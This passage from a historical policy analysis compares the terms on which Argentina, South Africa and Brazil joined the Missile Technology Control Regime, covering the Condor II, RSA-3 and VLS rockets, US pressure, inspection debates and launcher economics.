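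The MTCR itself gave Argentina a seat at its meetings and access to the intelligence members share there. Ozga lists as one of the regime's weaknesses that membership gave countries no specific positive incentive to abandon a missile. Individual governments had to supply the incentives, and they could change or withdraw them without consulting the regime.

### The Radicals' proposal

In March 1993 the deputies of the main opposition party, Alfonsín's Radical Civic Union, argued that Argentina should enter the regime "without accepting the precondition of destroying our country's ability to possess components". They urged Menem to refuse reported American demands that he destroy the fuel-mixing and other equipment at Falda del Carmen. They wanted other countries to recognise Argentina's right to a plant for solid-fuel components, under international controls that would guarantee its peaceful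 use.

The Radicals had a reasonable case, because the MTCR's rules did not forbid members from owning such a plant but would prevent Argentina from buying a replacement from another member.

Nuclear inspection was a possible model for the controls, since the new agency Argentina shared with Brazil had shown that two rivals could check each other's sensitive plants. But nuclear inspectors can measure uranium and plutonium and look for missing material. Inspectors at Falda del Carmen could have counted motors and watched where they went, but if the owner had expelled them, it would still have had the skills and machinery to make missile motors. The Radicals were also poorly placed to ask for trust, because their own president had secretly approved the Condor's exports.

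Washington does not seem to have replied directly to the Radicals, but it clearly wanted the plant's equipment destroyed or handed over. On 1 March Todman had discussed with Juliá ways to destroy the plant. The invitation from Canberra came within days of the Radicals' statement and required Argentina to give up its Condor equipment. In September American officials were still demanding the plant's remaining machinery.

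Officials in Washington were nevertheless discussing an idea somewhat like the Radicals'. According to Ozga, a draft policy in September 1993 would have let countries acquire launcher technology under safeguards if they observed the MTCR, the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the bans on chemical and biological weapons. Several senators objected that new members could then export missile technology under the guise of space launch. The policy Clinton issued on 27 September committed the United States only to considering each export case by case. Argentina would not have qualified even under the draft, because it had not yet joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

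The Radicals got part of what they wanted. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's overview reports a 1993 decision to send critical hardware to the United States and tear down the plant. But the government showed journalists 45 buildings at the plant that September, and CONAE opened a satellite ground station there in 1997. The decision, if carried out, probably affected the production equipment more than the buildings.

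### Was there a promise about launchers?

No published source records a promise by Argentina to give up satellite launchers. The conditions Ozga reports from Canberra cover only the Condor's equipment. Press accounts of the February memorandum mention controls on technology but no ban on a launcher. Decree 603 restricts help for other countries' launchers. Decree 995 rejects offensive military uses of space and explicitly preserves Argentina's right to develop technology for peaceful purposes.

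Argentine officials also talked about launchers while seeking admission. On 23 August 1991, five days before the formal request to join, CONAE's president, Jorge Sahade, announced that Argentina, Brazil and Mexico would begin technical studies for a launcher. He is unlikely to have announced this if his government was about to offer to renounce launchers.

Clinton's policy of September 1993 came closest to a restriction. The United States would not encourage new MTCR members to develop new launchers, which it considered questionable on both economic and non-proliferation grounds. Argentina could therefore not expect American help with a launcher, but the policy did not require it to promise not to build one. Argentina had no launcher under construction at the time, so Washington had less reason to demand such a promise.

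The regime keeps its negotiations confidential, so Argentina may still have given a private assurance. If it did, the assurance did not last long or did not cover every kind of launcher, because in December 1998 the government announced plans for a launcher that would comply with the MTCR guidelines. The newspaper *Clarín* reported that the United States had given its approval.

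## South Africa: admission in return for giving up the launcher

Unlike Argentina, South Africa was developing a satellite launcher, the RSA-3, and had already test-flown rockets of the same family. The United States refused to back its admission to the MTCR unless South Africa gave up the launcher.

### A missile with a third stage

South Africa began looking for a long-range missile in the 1970s, while it was under United Nations arms embargoes and secretly developing nuclear weapons. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *South Africa Missile Overview*, Israel offered to sell it complete Jericho-1 missiles in 1975, but South Africa apparently preferred to build its own with Israeli designs and technical help. Mark Wade writes in *RSA* (2001), an entry in his online encyclopedia of spaceflight, that South Africa gave Israel uranium and test facilities in exchange. South Africa ended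 its nuclear programme in 1989, dismantled its six bombs and joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in July 1991.

Israel's main contribution was a solid-fuel motor of about ten tonnes, designed for its Jericho-2 missile. The RSA-3 stacked two of these motors under a small spherical third stage. It was meant to put a 330 kg surveillance satellite into low orbit. Wade's *RSA-3* gives its length as 17.6 m and its weight as 23.6 tonnes, nearly five times the published weight of the Condor II. Each large motor held 9 tonnes of propellant, about twenty times the amount that puts a motor in the MTCR's Category I.

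Wade's flight plan shows how close the RSA-3 was to a medium-range missile. The two large motors would have brought the upper part of the rocket to 3.2 km/s. The third stage would then have taken the satellite to 7.5 km/s, and the Earth's rotation would have supplied the rest of the speed needed for orbit. If the builders had replaced everything above the second motor with a 1,500 kg warhead, the rocket equation implies a speed of about 4.1 km/s, enough for a range of about 1,900 km.

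The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Design Characteristics of South Africa's Ballistic Missiles and Rockets* (2011) lists the same range for the RSA-2, a missile made of the same two motors. The RSA-2's range is almost twice that planned for the Condor II, and its warhead is about three times as heavy.

Wade treats the name RSA-2 as conjecture. But *Visit of Air Force Base Swartkop, South Africa* (2025), nonproliferation.eu's account of a talk by André Buys, who knew the programme first-hand, also describes the RSA-3 as a derivative of two earlier missiles. It says the rocket had two roles, as a mobile deterrent and as a satellite launcher. The RSA-3 had a mobile launcher, as a missile would.

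On 5 July 1989 a rocket from the Overberg test range, on South Africa's southern coast, flew 1,450 km out to sea. Armscor, the state arms company, called it a booster rocket. American intelligence officials thought its exhaust plume looked strikingly like a Jericho-2's. A second flight followed on 19 November 1990. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) includes it in an account of the Overberg tests, more plausibly than the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *South Africa Missile Chronology* (2011), which places it in the Judean Hills in Israel.

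Wade and nonproliferation.eu both list three tests, so one may have gone unreported at the time. A source interviewed for the Nuclear Threat Initiative thought the July 1989 flight could have been part of Israel's own test series. If so, the flight is weaker evidence of what South African engineers could do alone.

### An offer made and withdrawn

In July 1991 George Bush lifted most American sanctions against apartheid. That autumn his State Department imposed new sanctions on Armscor for importing missile technology from Israel. For two years, American officials were to deny Armscor licences for controlled goods, sign no government contracts with it and bar imports of its products, even if the remaining general sanctions ended.

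Bush spared Israel similar penalties, partly to protect an upcoming Middle East peace conference, but only after Israel agreed to restrict its missile exports. In January 1992 Israel announced that it would follow the MTCR guidelines and stop working with South Africa on ballistic missiles. So South Africa, like Argentina, had lost its main supplier before it gave up its rocket.

Henry Sokolski's *Ending South Africa's Rocket Program* (1993) is the fullest account of the negotiations. Sokolski worked on non-proliferation at the Pentagon and was one of the three American negotiators. He uses the story to argue that economic pressure is effective against rocket programmes and inspection is not, and he presents his own part in the talks favourably. He also makes at least one mistake, calling Robert Gates the national security adviser when Gates was the deputy.

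By his account, the State Department expected the sanctions to do little harm, since South Africa was already under embargo. But within 48 hours President F. W. de Klerk called Bush to protest. Bush had not known about the sanctions, and he was trying to persuade Congress and other governments to lift their own sanctions on South Africa. Reginald Bartholomew, the State Department official who had complained in 1990 that the Condor kept dying, hurriedly offered the South African ambassador a deal. South Africa could keep a "peaceful" launcher if it accepted some form of inspection, renounced military missiles and followed the MTCR's export rules. The United States would then lift the sanctions.

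Bartholomew had not consulted the Pentagon or the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency. Sokolski circulated a memo arguing that inspectors could not ensure that a launcher was used only for peaceful purposes, and that this one would lose money. The State Department's officials for South Africa, who disliked doing favours for an outgoing white minority government, supported the memo. After two interagency meetings, the administration withdrew the offer.

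The White House's *Memorandum of Telephone Conversation* (1991) supports part of this story. It records a later call, on 11 December 1991, in which de Klerk thanked Bush for his "positive attitude on the missile problem" and said South Africa wanted to join the MTCR. Bush expected technical experts to meet in January or February. The declassified text does not mention an inspected launcher, but de Klerk's thanks would make sense if he believed the first offer still stood.

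### "What do we get?"

The Cape Town talks probably took place in early 1992, though Sokolski does not date them. That February, South African security sources were already complaining to the press that Washington wanted the country to abandon its satellite launcher.

On the first morning, the Americans presented their new terms. The sanctions would stay until South Africa stopped importing missile technology and controlled its own exports. The United States would support South Africa's membership of the MTCR only if it abandoned the launcher. The ambassador objected that he had heard something quite different in Washington. Other South Africans said they had too much invested to stop.

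At dinner that evening, the foreign minister, Pik Botha, asked what South Africa would get for giving up its rocket. Richard Clarke of the State Department answered that it could "join the family of nations" and the MTCR. Botha objected that everyone working on the project would lose their jobs. Sokolski replied that South Africa would gain up to a billion dollars and more than 1,000 trained aerospace engineers, because it would no longer be using them on the rocket. A member of parliament at the table complained that he had been told the project would make money.

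The answer was clever, but the United States was offering South Africa only what the country already owned. Botha's worry about jobs also proved justified. In March 1994 sixteen scientists threatened to reveal weapons secrets unless they received $1 million in unemployment benefits, and Armscor had to get a court order to keep them quiet.

According to Sokolski, the government stopped subsidising the launcher after hearing the American economic case against it, and told its managers to make it profitable. In October 1992 Somchem, which made the propellant, test-fired a large motor as part of a study of the commercial launch market. The managers spent about a year looking for customers in Europe and found almost none.

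Sokolski adds that International Monetary Fund (IMF) officials warned South Africa that they would find it hard to approve new loans while it funded the rocket. Such a warning would have mattered a great deal. According to the White House memorandum, de Klerk pressed Bush in the December call for assurances of support at the IMF, which he called "very important to us". Bush promised only to look into it. Neither man tied the loans to the missile in the declassified text, so the claim of a direct link depends on Sokolski.

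On 30 June 1993 the government announced that it was ending the programme. Botha gave commercial reasons and said the decision would also "allay suspicions" about ballistic missiles. Western diplomats told reporters that heavy American pressure had been decisive. They said Washington feared that a future African National Congress government might share the technology with friends such as Libya.

The rocket had also lost its military purpose. The last Cuban troops had left Angola in May 1991, and military funding ended in 1992. The launcher then needed paying customers, who were harder to find because the United States had sanctioned Armscor and pressed Israel to withdraw from the project. American pressure thus contributed to the poor commercial prospects that Botha cited.

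### The economics of a small launcher

The economic case came from Brian Chow's RAND study. Sokolski had commissioned the study for the Pentagon, and Chow thanks him for his comments, so it is not independent support for his position. But Chow explains his method in enough detail for readers to check it.

Chow calculated the figures for Brazil, which had published the most data, and extended the result to other countries. He ignored money already spent and compared the remaining development cost with 15 years of income after expenses, requiring a real return of 10 per cent a year. He deliberately assumed a generous market of 56 small satellites a year, seven times the recent number, with half of them flying on small launchers. Brazil would win four of those 28 launches and earn about $20 million a year.

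| Brazilian plan | Result in 1992 dollars | Share of future investment recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Small launchers only | Loss of $50 million | 35 per cent |
| Small and large launchers, with foreign licences | Loss of $250 million | 30 per cent |
| Small and large launchers, without licences | Loss of $850 million | 20 per cent |
| Small launchers and ballistic missiles | Profit of up to $250 million | More than 100 per cent |

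These figures assume that Brazil's rockets would be as reliable as its competitors'. America's early small launchers needed an average of 57 flights to become even 75 per cent reliable, so the real losses could have been larger. The profit in the last row depends on missile exports and on other suppliers staying out of that market. Sokolski saw this danger in South Africa, where a launcher that lost money might tempt its owners to sell missile technology to Iran, Iraq or Libya.

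Chow had no comparable figures for South Africa and grouped it with countries that had young programmes, which would have to invest more than Brazil and could not expect to sell more. This is the weakest step in his argument, because South Africa had flown motors of a type that had already put Israeli satellites into orbit, while Brazil's test rockets had failed in 1985 and 1987. Chow estimated that Brazil still had to spend $89 million to complete a small launcher. On his figures, a country with the same sales would break even if it had only about $30 million left to spend, and South Africa may have been closer to that than he assumed. South Africa's failure to find customers is better evidence than Chow's grouping that its launcher would have lost money.

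Chow also told the officials in Cape Town who said they had too much invested that South Africa could not get its money back by spending more. The country had put about 5 billion rand into the space programme, according to Campbell (2019), in *Assessment of the potential for developing a micro-launcher industry in South Africa*. That was roughly two billion dollars at the exchange rates of the time.

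But a government may still have reason to build a launcher that loses money, because the subsidy buys independence and prestige. Sokolski himself writes that no American launch company would have broken even had it paid the full cost of developing its rockets, which the US government had covered. Chow replied that satellites bring as much prestige as launchers, and that a small launcher could not lift the communications satellites South Africa needed most. These are good arguments for a country with urgent needs in housing and education, but they would not persuade a government that wanted to launch its own spy satellites.

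### Could inspectors have kept the launcher peaceful?

Sokolski objected to Bartholomew's offer on technical grounds. He said that factories for launchers and intercontinental missiles are "virtually identical", and that engineers could reprogram a launcher to fly as a missile "in a matter of hours", so inspectors would raise the alarm too late for anyone to act.

This argument treats detecting a diversion and preventing one as the same thing. Inspectors could probably detect a diversion quite well. A motor with nine tonnes of propellant is much easier to track than a few kilograms of plutonium, and in Iraq the UN's inspectors traced two motors to Argentina by their serial numbers. Even Chow, who opposed inspected launchers, thought an international agency could probably guard against the diversion of rocket parts as well as the IAEA did for nuclear material, as long as the country kept to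 the agreement. He was more worried about a government that openly broke the agreement, because inspectors can report the breach but cannot stop it.

Chow estimates that the rest of the world would have between several months and five years of warning of a missile with a range of more than 300 km, far longer than Sokolski estimates. The lower figure is based on Iraq, which began firing the Al-Husayn at Iran in large numbers seven months after the missile's first test flight. The five-year figure applies to ranges well over 1,000 km, where engineers have to master high-speed re-entry and test the whole missile.

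The two estimates have different starting points. Sokolski's estimate of hours covers only the new flight instructions, so he assumes a finished rocket with a working re-entry vehicle and a warhead ready to fit. A government could prepare the re-entry vehicle and warhead in secret, away from the launcher plant. But South Africa had just dismantled its nuclear weapons and opened its nuclear plants to the IAEA, so it could not have turned an RSA-3 into a nuclear missile within hours.

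The claim also fits solid-fuel launchers built from missile motors best. The RSA-3 was an extreme case, since it could be kept fuelled and ready, and moved on its own vehicle. The claim fits poorly for a large launcher that burns liquid hydrogen and oxygen, because crews have to fuel it at a fixed pad shortly before launch, where satellites can see it and bombers can reach it. Chow disagreed with some planners' conclusion that liquid-fuel technology was safe to export, pointing out that the Scud ran on liquid fuel and that even a vulnerable missile on a fixed pad can be used to threaten a first strike.

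Chow's better objection is that, even under full inspection, engineers could use what they learned from the launcher to improve any shorter-range missiles the agreement allowed. But he was asking whether MTCR members should supply launcher technology to countries that accepted inspection, whereas South Africa wanted to keep a rocket it had largely built. Its engineers would remember how to build it even if the programme ended.

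Destroying the plant could still delay any attempt to restart the program. Under inspection alone, as in the Radicals' plan for Falda del Carmen, a government could expel the inspectors and keep its machinery. If the machinery had been demolished, the government would first have to rebuild it, and others would have a good chance of noticing. This is a stronger reason for Washington's demand than Sokolski's claim about hours, and it holds even if inspection is useful.

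### What South Africa destroyed and what it kept

South Africa carried out the demolition under American supervision, and the State Department paid for some of it. Workers cut the steel out of the pits where Somchem had cast its large motors and sealed the pits with concrete. They also demolished the large X-ray equipment, of the kind Argentina had wanted to mothball. Somchem disposed of its remaining propellant and casings. In November 1994 the State Department committed $500,000 to removing the buildings at the Rooi Els motor test site, which became a nature reserve.

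Houwteq, the main contractor, took apart its rocket components and collected the technical data from its subcontractors. The Nuclear Threat Initiative says that the company "sequesters" these data, which suggests that it locked them away rather than destroying them. One RSA-3 survives in the air force museum near Pretoria.

Gottschalk (2010), in *South Africa's space programme*, records that the country also kept its satellite assembly and testing facilities and the launch range at Overberg, including the range's tracking equipment. South Africa therefore gave up making large solid-fuel motors but kept nearly everything else a space programme needs. This was a clearer division than Argentina's, where decree 995 left officials to decide which parts could serve a peaceful purpose.

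The workforce was harder to preserve. The RSA-3 programme employed 1,300 to 1,500 people in 50 to 70 companies and public bodies at its peak in 1992. Houwteq's staff at Overberg fell from 500 in 1992 to 28 by 1997.

### Three dates for the end, and one for admission

Sources date the end of the launcher programme to 1993, 1994 or 1995. On 30 June 1993 the government announced that it would end the programme. Wade and nonproliferation.eu put the cancellation in 1994, when South Africa made a formal commitment to the United States. *U.S. and South Africa Sign Missile Non-Proliferation Agreement* (McCurry 1994), a State Department announcement, describes two documents signed in Pretoria on 3 October. One bound South Africa to the MTCR's export rules, and the other set out the steps for ending the launcher programme. No comparable document is known for Argentina.

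The third date is almost certainly a mistake. SA Communication Service's *South Africa Becomes a Member of the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR)* (1995), a government press statement of 14 September, says South Africa announced the end of the launcher "as far back as 30 June 1995". That would be an odd way to describe an event eleven weeks earlier, and the day and month match the 1993 announcement. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's chronology repeats the mistake as a separate event. Some of the physical work did last into 1995. According to the Wisconsin Project's *South Africa Gives Up Nukes and Missiles; Now Gets High-Tech Imports*, South Africa demolished its key rocket sites in the summer before it joined the regime.

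South Africa published its export regulations in October 1994. In November, the South African Council for Non-proliferation's *Report on the Bilateral Agreement with the United States* (1994) indicated that Washington would welcome a bid. South Africa applied in December and became a member on 13 September 1995, after nine months, while Argentina had waited 27. But de Klerk had told Bush in 1991 that he wanted to join, and most of the wait came before the application, while South Africa was giving up its launcher. Brazil, admitted the same year, was allowed to keep its own.

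South Africa eventually got a somewhat better answer to Botha's question than the one he heard at dinner. The 1994 agreement let it bring in foreign launchers temporarily to put satellites into orbit, if both governments agreed that this would not help anyone build missiles. In June 1994 the United States had also raised South Africa's trading status to the level of Hungary and the Czech Republic. The Wisconsin Project describes access to high-technology and military markets as South Africa's reward for its renunciation.

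The companies that had built the rocket gained less. The State Department still barred sales of defence goods to Armscor and Denel, the state company that had taken over most of Armscor's subsidiaries, because American prosecutors had brought a criminal case over arms smuggling in 1991. Armscor pleaded no contest in February 1997, seventeen months after South Africa's admission, and paid a $1 million fine.

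## Brazil: admission with the launcher kept

Four weeks after South Africa joined the MTCR, the members admitted Brazil, which was still building a satellite launcher. The United States had spent years persuading other countries not to help Brazil build it, and until September 1993 American policy was to keep a country in Brazil's position out of the regime.

### One family of rockets

Brazil began developing its Sonda sounding rockets in the 1960s with American help. In 1979 its military government adopted a larger plan to build satellites, a launcher to carry them and a launch centre at Alcântara, close to the equator. The launcher became known as the VLS, from the Portuguese for "satellite launch vehicle".

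The VLS was developed from the Sonda IV, a seven-tonne rocket that first flew in November 1984. According to FAS's *Brazil*, the Sonda IV could carry 500 kg over 600 km, twice the MTCR's Category I range threshold for that payload. The VLS had three stages, with four more motors strapped around the base. It weighed about 50 tonnes and was meant to put a 200 kg satellite into orbit at an altitude of 750 km. FAS estimated that it could also carry 500 kg about 10,000 km, far enough to threaten the United States.

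In the mid-1980s two Brazilian companies began turning the Sonda technology into ballistic missiles. *Brazil's Accession to the MTCR* (Bowen, 1996) lists four missiles in Avibras's SS series and four in Orbita's MB/EE series, with planned ranges from 150 to 1,000 km. The SS-300 was to carry 1,000 kg over 300 km, so it would have flown much further with a 500 kg warhead. Brazil wanted a response to Argentina's Condor II, and the companies wanted exports. Libya reportedly offered Brazil a $2 billion arms deal in return for help with missiles.

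Brazil turned a launcher into a missile, whereas South Africa had done the opposite. The MTCR's founders had this danger in mind when they put launchers under the same rules as missiles.

Military control of the space programme made the danger look greater. The chief of staff of the armed forces chaired the commission that ran it, an Air Force research centre developed the VLS, and from 1986 the armed forces' joint command coordinated all missile work. The military also had a secret nuclear weapons programme. Richard Speier's *A Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty for Missiles?* cites Brazilian press reports from 1983 that the VLS would give the country a way to deliver a nuclear warhead. President Fernando Collor ended the nuclear programme in 1990. Collor threw a symbolic shovelful of cement into a shaft that the military had drilled for its first nuclear test, according to *Prospective U.S.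 Policy on Technology and Arms Transfers to South America* (Farrar, 1996).

Outsiders also could not assume that rocket technology sold to Brazil would stay there. Avibras sold Iraq an estimated 66 launchers for its Astros II artillery rockets, which also used Sonda technology. Brazilian engineers reportedly helped Iraq extend the range of its Scuds, and 21 rocket engineers came home from Iraq in the months before the Gulf War.

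### Engines, casings and guidance

The largest offer of foreign help came from France. In 1989 Arianespace, which sells launches on Europe's Ariane rocket, was bidding to launch two Brazilian satellites. To improve its bid, it offered Brazil the Ariane's Viking engines and the technology to make them. Its American competitor, McDonnell Douglas, could not match the offer without breaking US export law.

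Gary Milhollin and Gerard White, who campaigned against nuclear proliferation, attacked the deal in the New Republic's *The Brazilian Bomb* (1990). They wrote that European companies would also train Brazilian engineers in guidance, on-board computers and the launching of multistage rockets. One of the companies, MAN of West Germany, had also been on Consen's list of suppliers for the Condor II. The training may have helped the VLS more than the engine did, because the Viking burned liquid fuel and every stage of the VLS burned solid fuel.

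France dropped the offer in the early 1990s after the Bush administration objected. White House officials argued that Brazil had a history of using its civilian space technology for military rockets. This was a stronger argument than saying that launchers and missiles are alike, because Avibras and Orbita had already shown how civilian technology could be transferred to military rockets.

Washington was less strict about its own help to Brazil. Bowen (1997), in *U.S. Policy on Ballistic Missile Proliferation*, describes a dispute over seven Brazilian rocket casings sent to the United States for heat treatment to strengthen the metal. The Pentagon considered the work a clear breach of American policy. The State Department wanted to return the casings, because a refusal would weaken Collor, who favoured non-proliferation. The State Department won, but it cancelled the licences for further work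 of this kind. The Pentagon responded by commissioning Brian Chow's study of the economics of small launchers, which American negotiators later used in Cape Town.

In June 1992 the Commerce Department put Brazil on a published list of missile projects of concern. In a cable sent shortly before publication, the Brazilian Embassy in Washington (1992) reported that the list named the Sonda III and IV, the SS-300, the SS-1000, the MB/EE series and the VLS. An American company needed a licence to export any item, however ordinary, if it learned that the buyer would use it in one of these projects. But the Americans attached a friendly note crediting Brazil with accepting nuclear inspections, drafting an export-control law and planning to move its space programme to a civilian agency.

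By then the VLS most needed a guidance system. A 1992 Pentagon study found the programme especially weak in inertial navigation and control, the same weakness that had stopped the Condor II. In 1995 Colonel Thiago Ribeiro, the VLS manager at the aeronautics ministry, told a São Paulo newspaper that his team had been forced to obtain parts on the "international black market". According to Furniss's report of the interview in *Flight International*, Ribeiro listed Russia, France, Italy and Germany as sources and added: "We even bought parts from the USA, despite the embargo."

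Ribeiro said Brazil had now mastered guidance. Bowen doubted it, because a year later Brazil still could not complete the rocket's inertial guidance system. Both could be partly right, since Ribeiro's team had bought parts and software rather than a complete unit, and still had to make them work together in flight.

Bowen concludes that the embargo had brought the VLS almost to a standstill. But the embargo cannot account for all of the delay. Brazil meant to launch the VLS in 1985, and by the end of 1984 it had put off the first flight to 1989, before the MTCR was announced in 1987. Speier, who supported the embargo, says the launcher was also short of money. The embargo probably turned a late and underfunded programme into one that Brazil could not finish without foreign consent.

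### What Washington changed in September 1993

In May 1992 Reginald Bartholomew, the State Department official who had dealt with Argentina and South Africa, led a delegation to Brasília. The Brazilian Foreign Ministry (1992) afterwards told its Washington embassy that the talks had gone well, but that the "most delicate point" might be the MTCR's effect on the space programme. The ministry also wanted the new understanding to bring Brazil "specific benefits".

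The ministry had identified the main obstacle. According to Farrar, a State Department official who interviewed colleagues for his study, the United States then opposed membership for any developing country with an active missile or launcher programme. The Clinton administration dropped the objection to launcher programmes the following year.

The White House's *Nonproliferation And Export Control Policy* (1993), a fact sheet dated 27 September, sets three conditions for new members. They must subscribe to international non-proliferation standards, enforce effective export controls and "abandon offensive ballistic missile programs". It does not require them to give up space launchers or promise that they may keep them.

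Under the White House's export policy, the United States would not support the development or purchase of launchers in countries outside the MTCR. For members, it would not encourage "new space launch vehicle programs" but would consider exports for peaceful launchers case by case. It would keep its strong presumption against exporting complete launchers or their major components to any country.

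This wording suited Brazil. The VLS was fourteen years old, so Washington could tolerate it without encouraging a new programme. Once Brazil had joined, it could ask for American parts, though it had no guarantee of getting them. According to Bowen, the United States had previously presumed against such exports even to members. An administration official told him that the goal was to attract countries such as Brazil, Russia and South Africa, and perhaps India and Israel, by offering launch technology. The administration also wanted American companies to compete for this business.

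The policy therefore explains how Washington could support Brazil's admission without requiring it to scrap the VLS, but not why South Africa received harsher terms. South Africa had announced the end of its launcher three months before the fact sheet appeared, but it signed the dismantling agreement more than a year afterwards. Washington chose not to let South Africa keep the rocket, even though the new policy would have allowed it.

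Technical differences could have justified treating the two rockets differently. South Africa had flown rockets of the RSA-3's family and built a mobile launcher for the RSA-3, while Brazil's VLS, a cumbersome cluster of motors, had never flown and needed a fixed pad. But this distinction does not appear in the fact sheet, and no American official is on record using it to justify Brazil's terms. South Africa may simply have given up its rocket too early to get similar terms.

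### From a civilian agency to the vote in Bonn

Brazil had begun to change its policy before the United States did. An MTCR team visited in April 1992, the same month as the mission to Argentina, and Collor's government sent an export-control bill to the Brazilian Congress that year. Bowen traces the change to the 1988 constitution, which strengthened civilian authority. He adds that the end of the Condor II removed a main reason for Brazil's missiles, and that the VLS needed foreign technology. He also notes that Brazil hoped for a permanent seat on the UN Security Council and wanted to look responsible.

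In February 1994 Brazil created a civilian space agency to replace the military-led commission. It also announced that it would follow the MTCR guidelines and intended to join the regime. The armed forces remained involved in the launcher. *The Brazilian Export Control System* (Zaborsky, 2003) reported that, eight years after Brazil's admission, the Air Force and the agency ran the VLS jointly. Its head was Brigadier Tiago Ribeiro, apparently the same man who had described the black-market purchases.

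According to the 1995 edition of *Ballistic, Cruise Missile, and Missile Defense Systems*, the Clinton administration determined in May 1995 that Russia had transferred missile technology to Brazil. The technology was carbon fibre, which is used to make light, strong motor casings. Neither country was yet a member of the regime, so the 1990 American law called for sanctions on both buyer and seller. The administration waived them, explaining that Russia had promised to stop and that the United States wanted to encourage Brazil to become a full member.

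A Brazilian official argued that the 1994 pledge covered only selling missile technology, not buying it. He was right that the guidelines govern exports, but a supplier deciding whether to trust Brazil would also want to know whether it was secretly buying technology for its launcher. By then, Ribeiro had publicly said that Brazil was doing so.

On 18 August 1995 President Fernando Henrique Cardoso declared that Brazil did not possess, make or intend to make "long-range military missiles" able to carry weapons of mass destruction, and would not import or export them. He said Brazil would continue to develop space technology for peaceful purposes. Because the pledge covered only "military" missiles, it did not rule out the VLS satellite launcher, whatever its range.

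The last requirement was a law on exports. The Senate passed the bill on 5 October, and Cardoso approved it as Law 9112 on 10 October, the day the MTCR's members began their annual meeting in Bonn. The two-page law requires licences for listed military and dual-use goods and related services, and lets officials control unlisted goods that could contribute to weapons of mass destruction or the missiles that carry them. Companies that break it can lose the right to export, and individuals can go to prison for up to four years.

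The members voted to admit Brazil on 11 October, before they had any chance to see the law working. (Farrar dates the admission to November, but the MTCR announced it in its statement on the Bonn meeting of 10–12 October.) Farrar notes that nobody required Brazil to show a record of enforcement, and that the United States, which had helped Argentina set up its controls, left Brazil to set up its own. Argentina had waited almost twenty months between its export decree and its admission, and South Africa had waited eleven months. Brazil waited one day, although it had announced some controls the previous December.

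In return, Brazil had to end the SS-300, SS-600 and SS-1000, missiles it had little prospect of finishing. Avibras's exports had fallen from more than $300 million in 1987 to almost nothing in 1989, and the company had sought protection from its creditors in 1990. Orbita, which was developing the rival MB/EE missiles, had closed in 1991. As of late 1995, no operational flight tests of the longer-range SS missiles were known. Argentina also gave up a missile it had little prospect of finishing, but it had to hand over motors and guidance equipment as well. No comparable handover by Brazil is on record.

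Brazil expected access to technology in return. Before the vote, Ronaldo Sardenberg, the official in charge of strategic affairs, said membership would allow Germany to help with the VLS. Bowen names British Aerospace and the French company Sagem as possible suppliers of guidance equipment. Sagem had also been on Consen's list for the Condor II, so it might supply Brazil with the kind of equipment that Argentina had been obliged to surrender.

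### Three countries' terms

| Country and date of admission | What it gave up | What it kept | Who checked | What it was offered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Argentina, November 1993 | The Condor II, including finished motors and guidance systems | Most of the staff, the plant's buildings and the right to develop peaceful rockets | American officials, with Argentina's permission; Spain and other MTCR members helped with disposal | A joint satellite, access to sensitive American technology and support for admission |
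| South Africa, September 1995 | The RSA-3 launcher and the plant for casting its large motors | Satellite facilities, the Overberg range and the technical data | American officials, under a bilateral agreement | Support for admission, money for demolition and better access to American technology |
| Brazil, October 1995 | The SS missiles | The VLS, its factories and the Alcântara launch centre | An MTCR team visited in 1992; no published source records an inspection of the missile projects' end | Support for admission, a waiver of sanctions and possible exports for the VLS |

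Argentina's terms are harder to compare with the others because it had no launcher under construction. It lost equipment that a launcher programme could have used, although Bowen writes that the American policy changed too late for Argentina to keep "some form" of launcher.

Washington's terms differed most clearly between South Africa and Brazil. South Africa's rocket weighed less than half as much as Brazil's VLS and was designed to carry a heavier satellite, though probably to a lower orbit. South Africa had also given up its nuclear weapons and joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Brazil had accepted nuclear inspections and the Latin American treaty banning nuclear weapons, but had not signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty. A cable from the Brazilian Foreign Ministry (1996) reports that US Secretary of State Warren Christopher was pressing Brazil to sign months after its admission. If Washington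 had set its terms only by a country's record on nuclear weapons, South Africa should have received better terms than Brazil.

### A reward for persistence, or the price of a member

Speier wrote the most detailed criticism of Brazil's terms shortly before the Bonn meeting. According to an American diplomat's memoir, *MTCR* (2018), he had worked on missile proliferation at the Pentagon in the same period as Henry Sokolski. He shared Sokolski's view that a peaceful launcher cannot be kept separate from a missile, and argued that Clinton's policy would "gerrymander the regime to the immediate benefit of only one nation". He said the policy was unfair to South Africa, which was scrapping its launcher, and had left Argentine commentators asking whether their country should have turned the Condor into a launcher and kept it.

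Speier was more worried about the countries that would apply later. If the United States would bend the rules for a low-priority programme such as the VLS, he argued, India or Israel could demand much more. He blamed a "Brazil lobby" inside the American government. He also complained that NASA had endorsed the VLS launch site by firing sounding rockets from Alcântara in 1994. In Congress, Representative Jon Kyl called the new policy's results "potentially disastrous", and other critics said the MTCR was becoming a "missile supermarket" for its members.

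The administration replied that Brazil was more useful inside the regime. Brazil was an arms exporter that had supplied Iraq, and the MTCR could not control its sales while it remained outside. Requiring Brazil to scrap the VLS might have kept it out of the regime, still buying parts on the black market and from Russia. Bowen compares the arrangement to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which states renounce nuclear weapons but keep civilian nuclear power.

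Many Brazilians would not have considered South Africa's terms fair. The jurist José Monserrat Filho (1993) objected that the MTCR in practice decided which countries could have access to space, though he agreed that it was important to stop missiles from spreading. His objection was harder to dismiss because Brazil's launcher was older than the regime.

The evidence suggests that the United States accepted Brazil's launcher in order to bring Brazil into the regime. Officials gave that reason for both the 1993 policy and the 1995 waiver, and the 1992 Brazilian cable shows that the launcher had been the hardest issue. But the critics were right that countries with similar rockets received unequal terms, and that the country that kept its launcher did better. Brazil had still spent years under an embargo and had no working launcher. It won the right to keep trying to build one, with some prospect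 of foreign help.

Speier's warning about later applicants also proved at least partly right. Russia joined in 1995 under a special exception that let it keep its long-range missiles. By 1997, according to Bowen, Ukraine wanted to join on the same terms as Russia and refused to give up its Scuds. Washington was not asking Ukraine to give up its launchers.

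## What became of civil space launch in the three countries

As far as the public record shows, none of the three countries has put a satellite into orbit on its own rocket. All three have satellites in space, launched by other countries. Brazil kept its launcher when it joined the MTCR, but has had no more success in reaching orbit than South Africa, which demolished its rocket motor plant.

### Argentina's satellites

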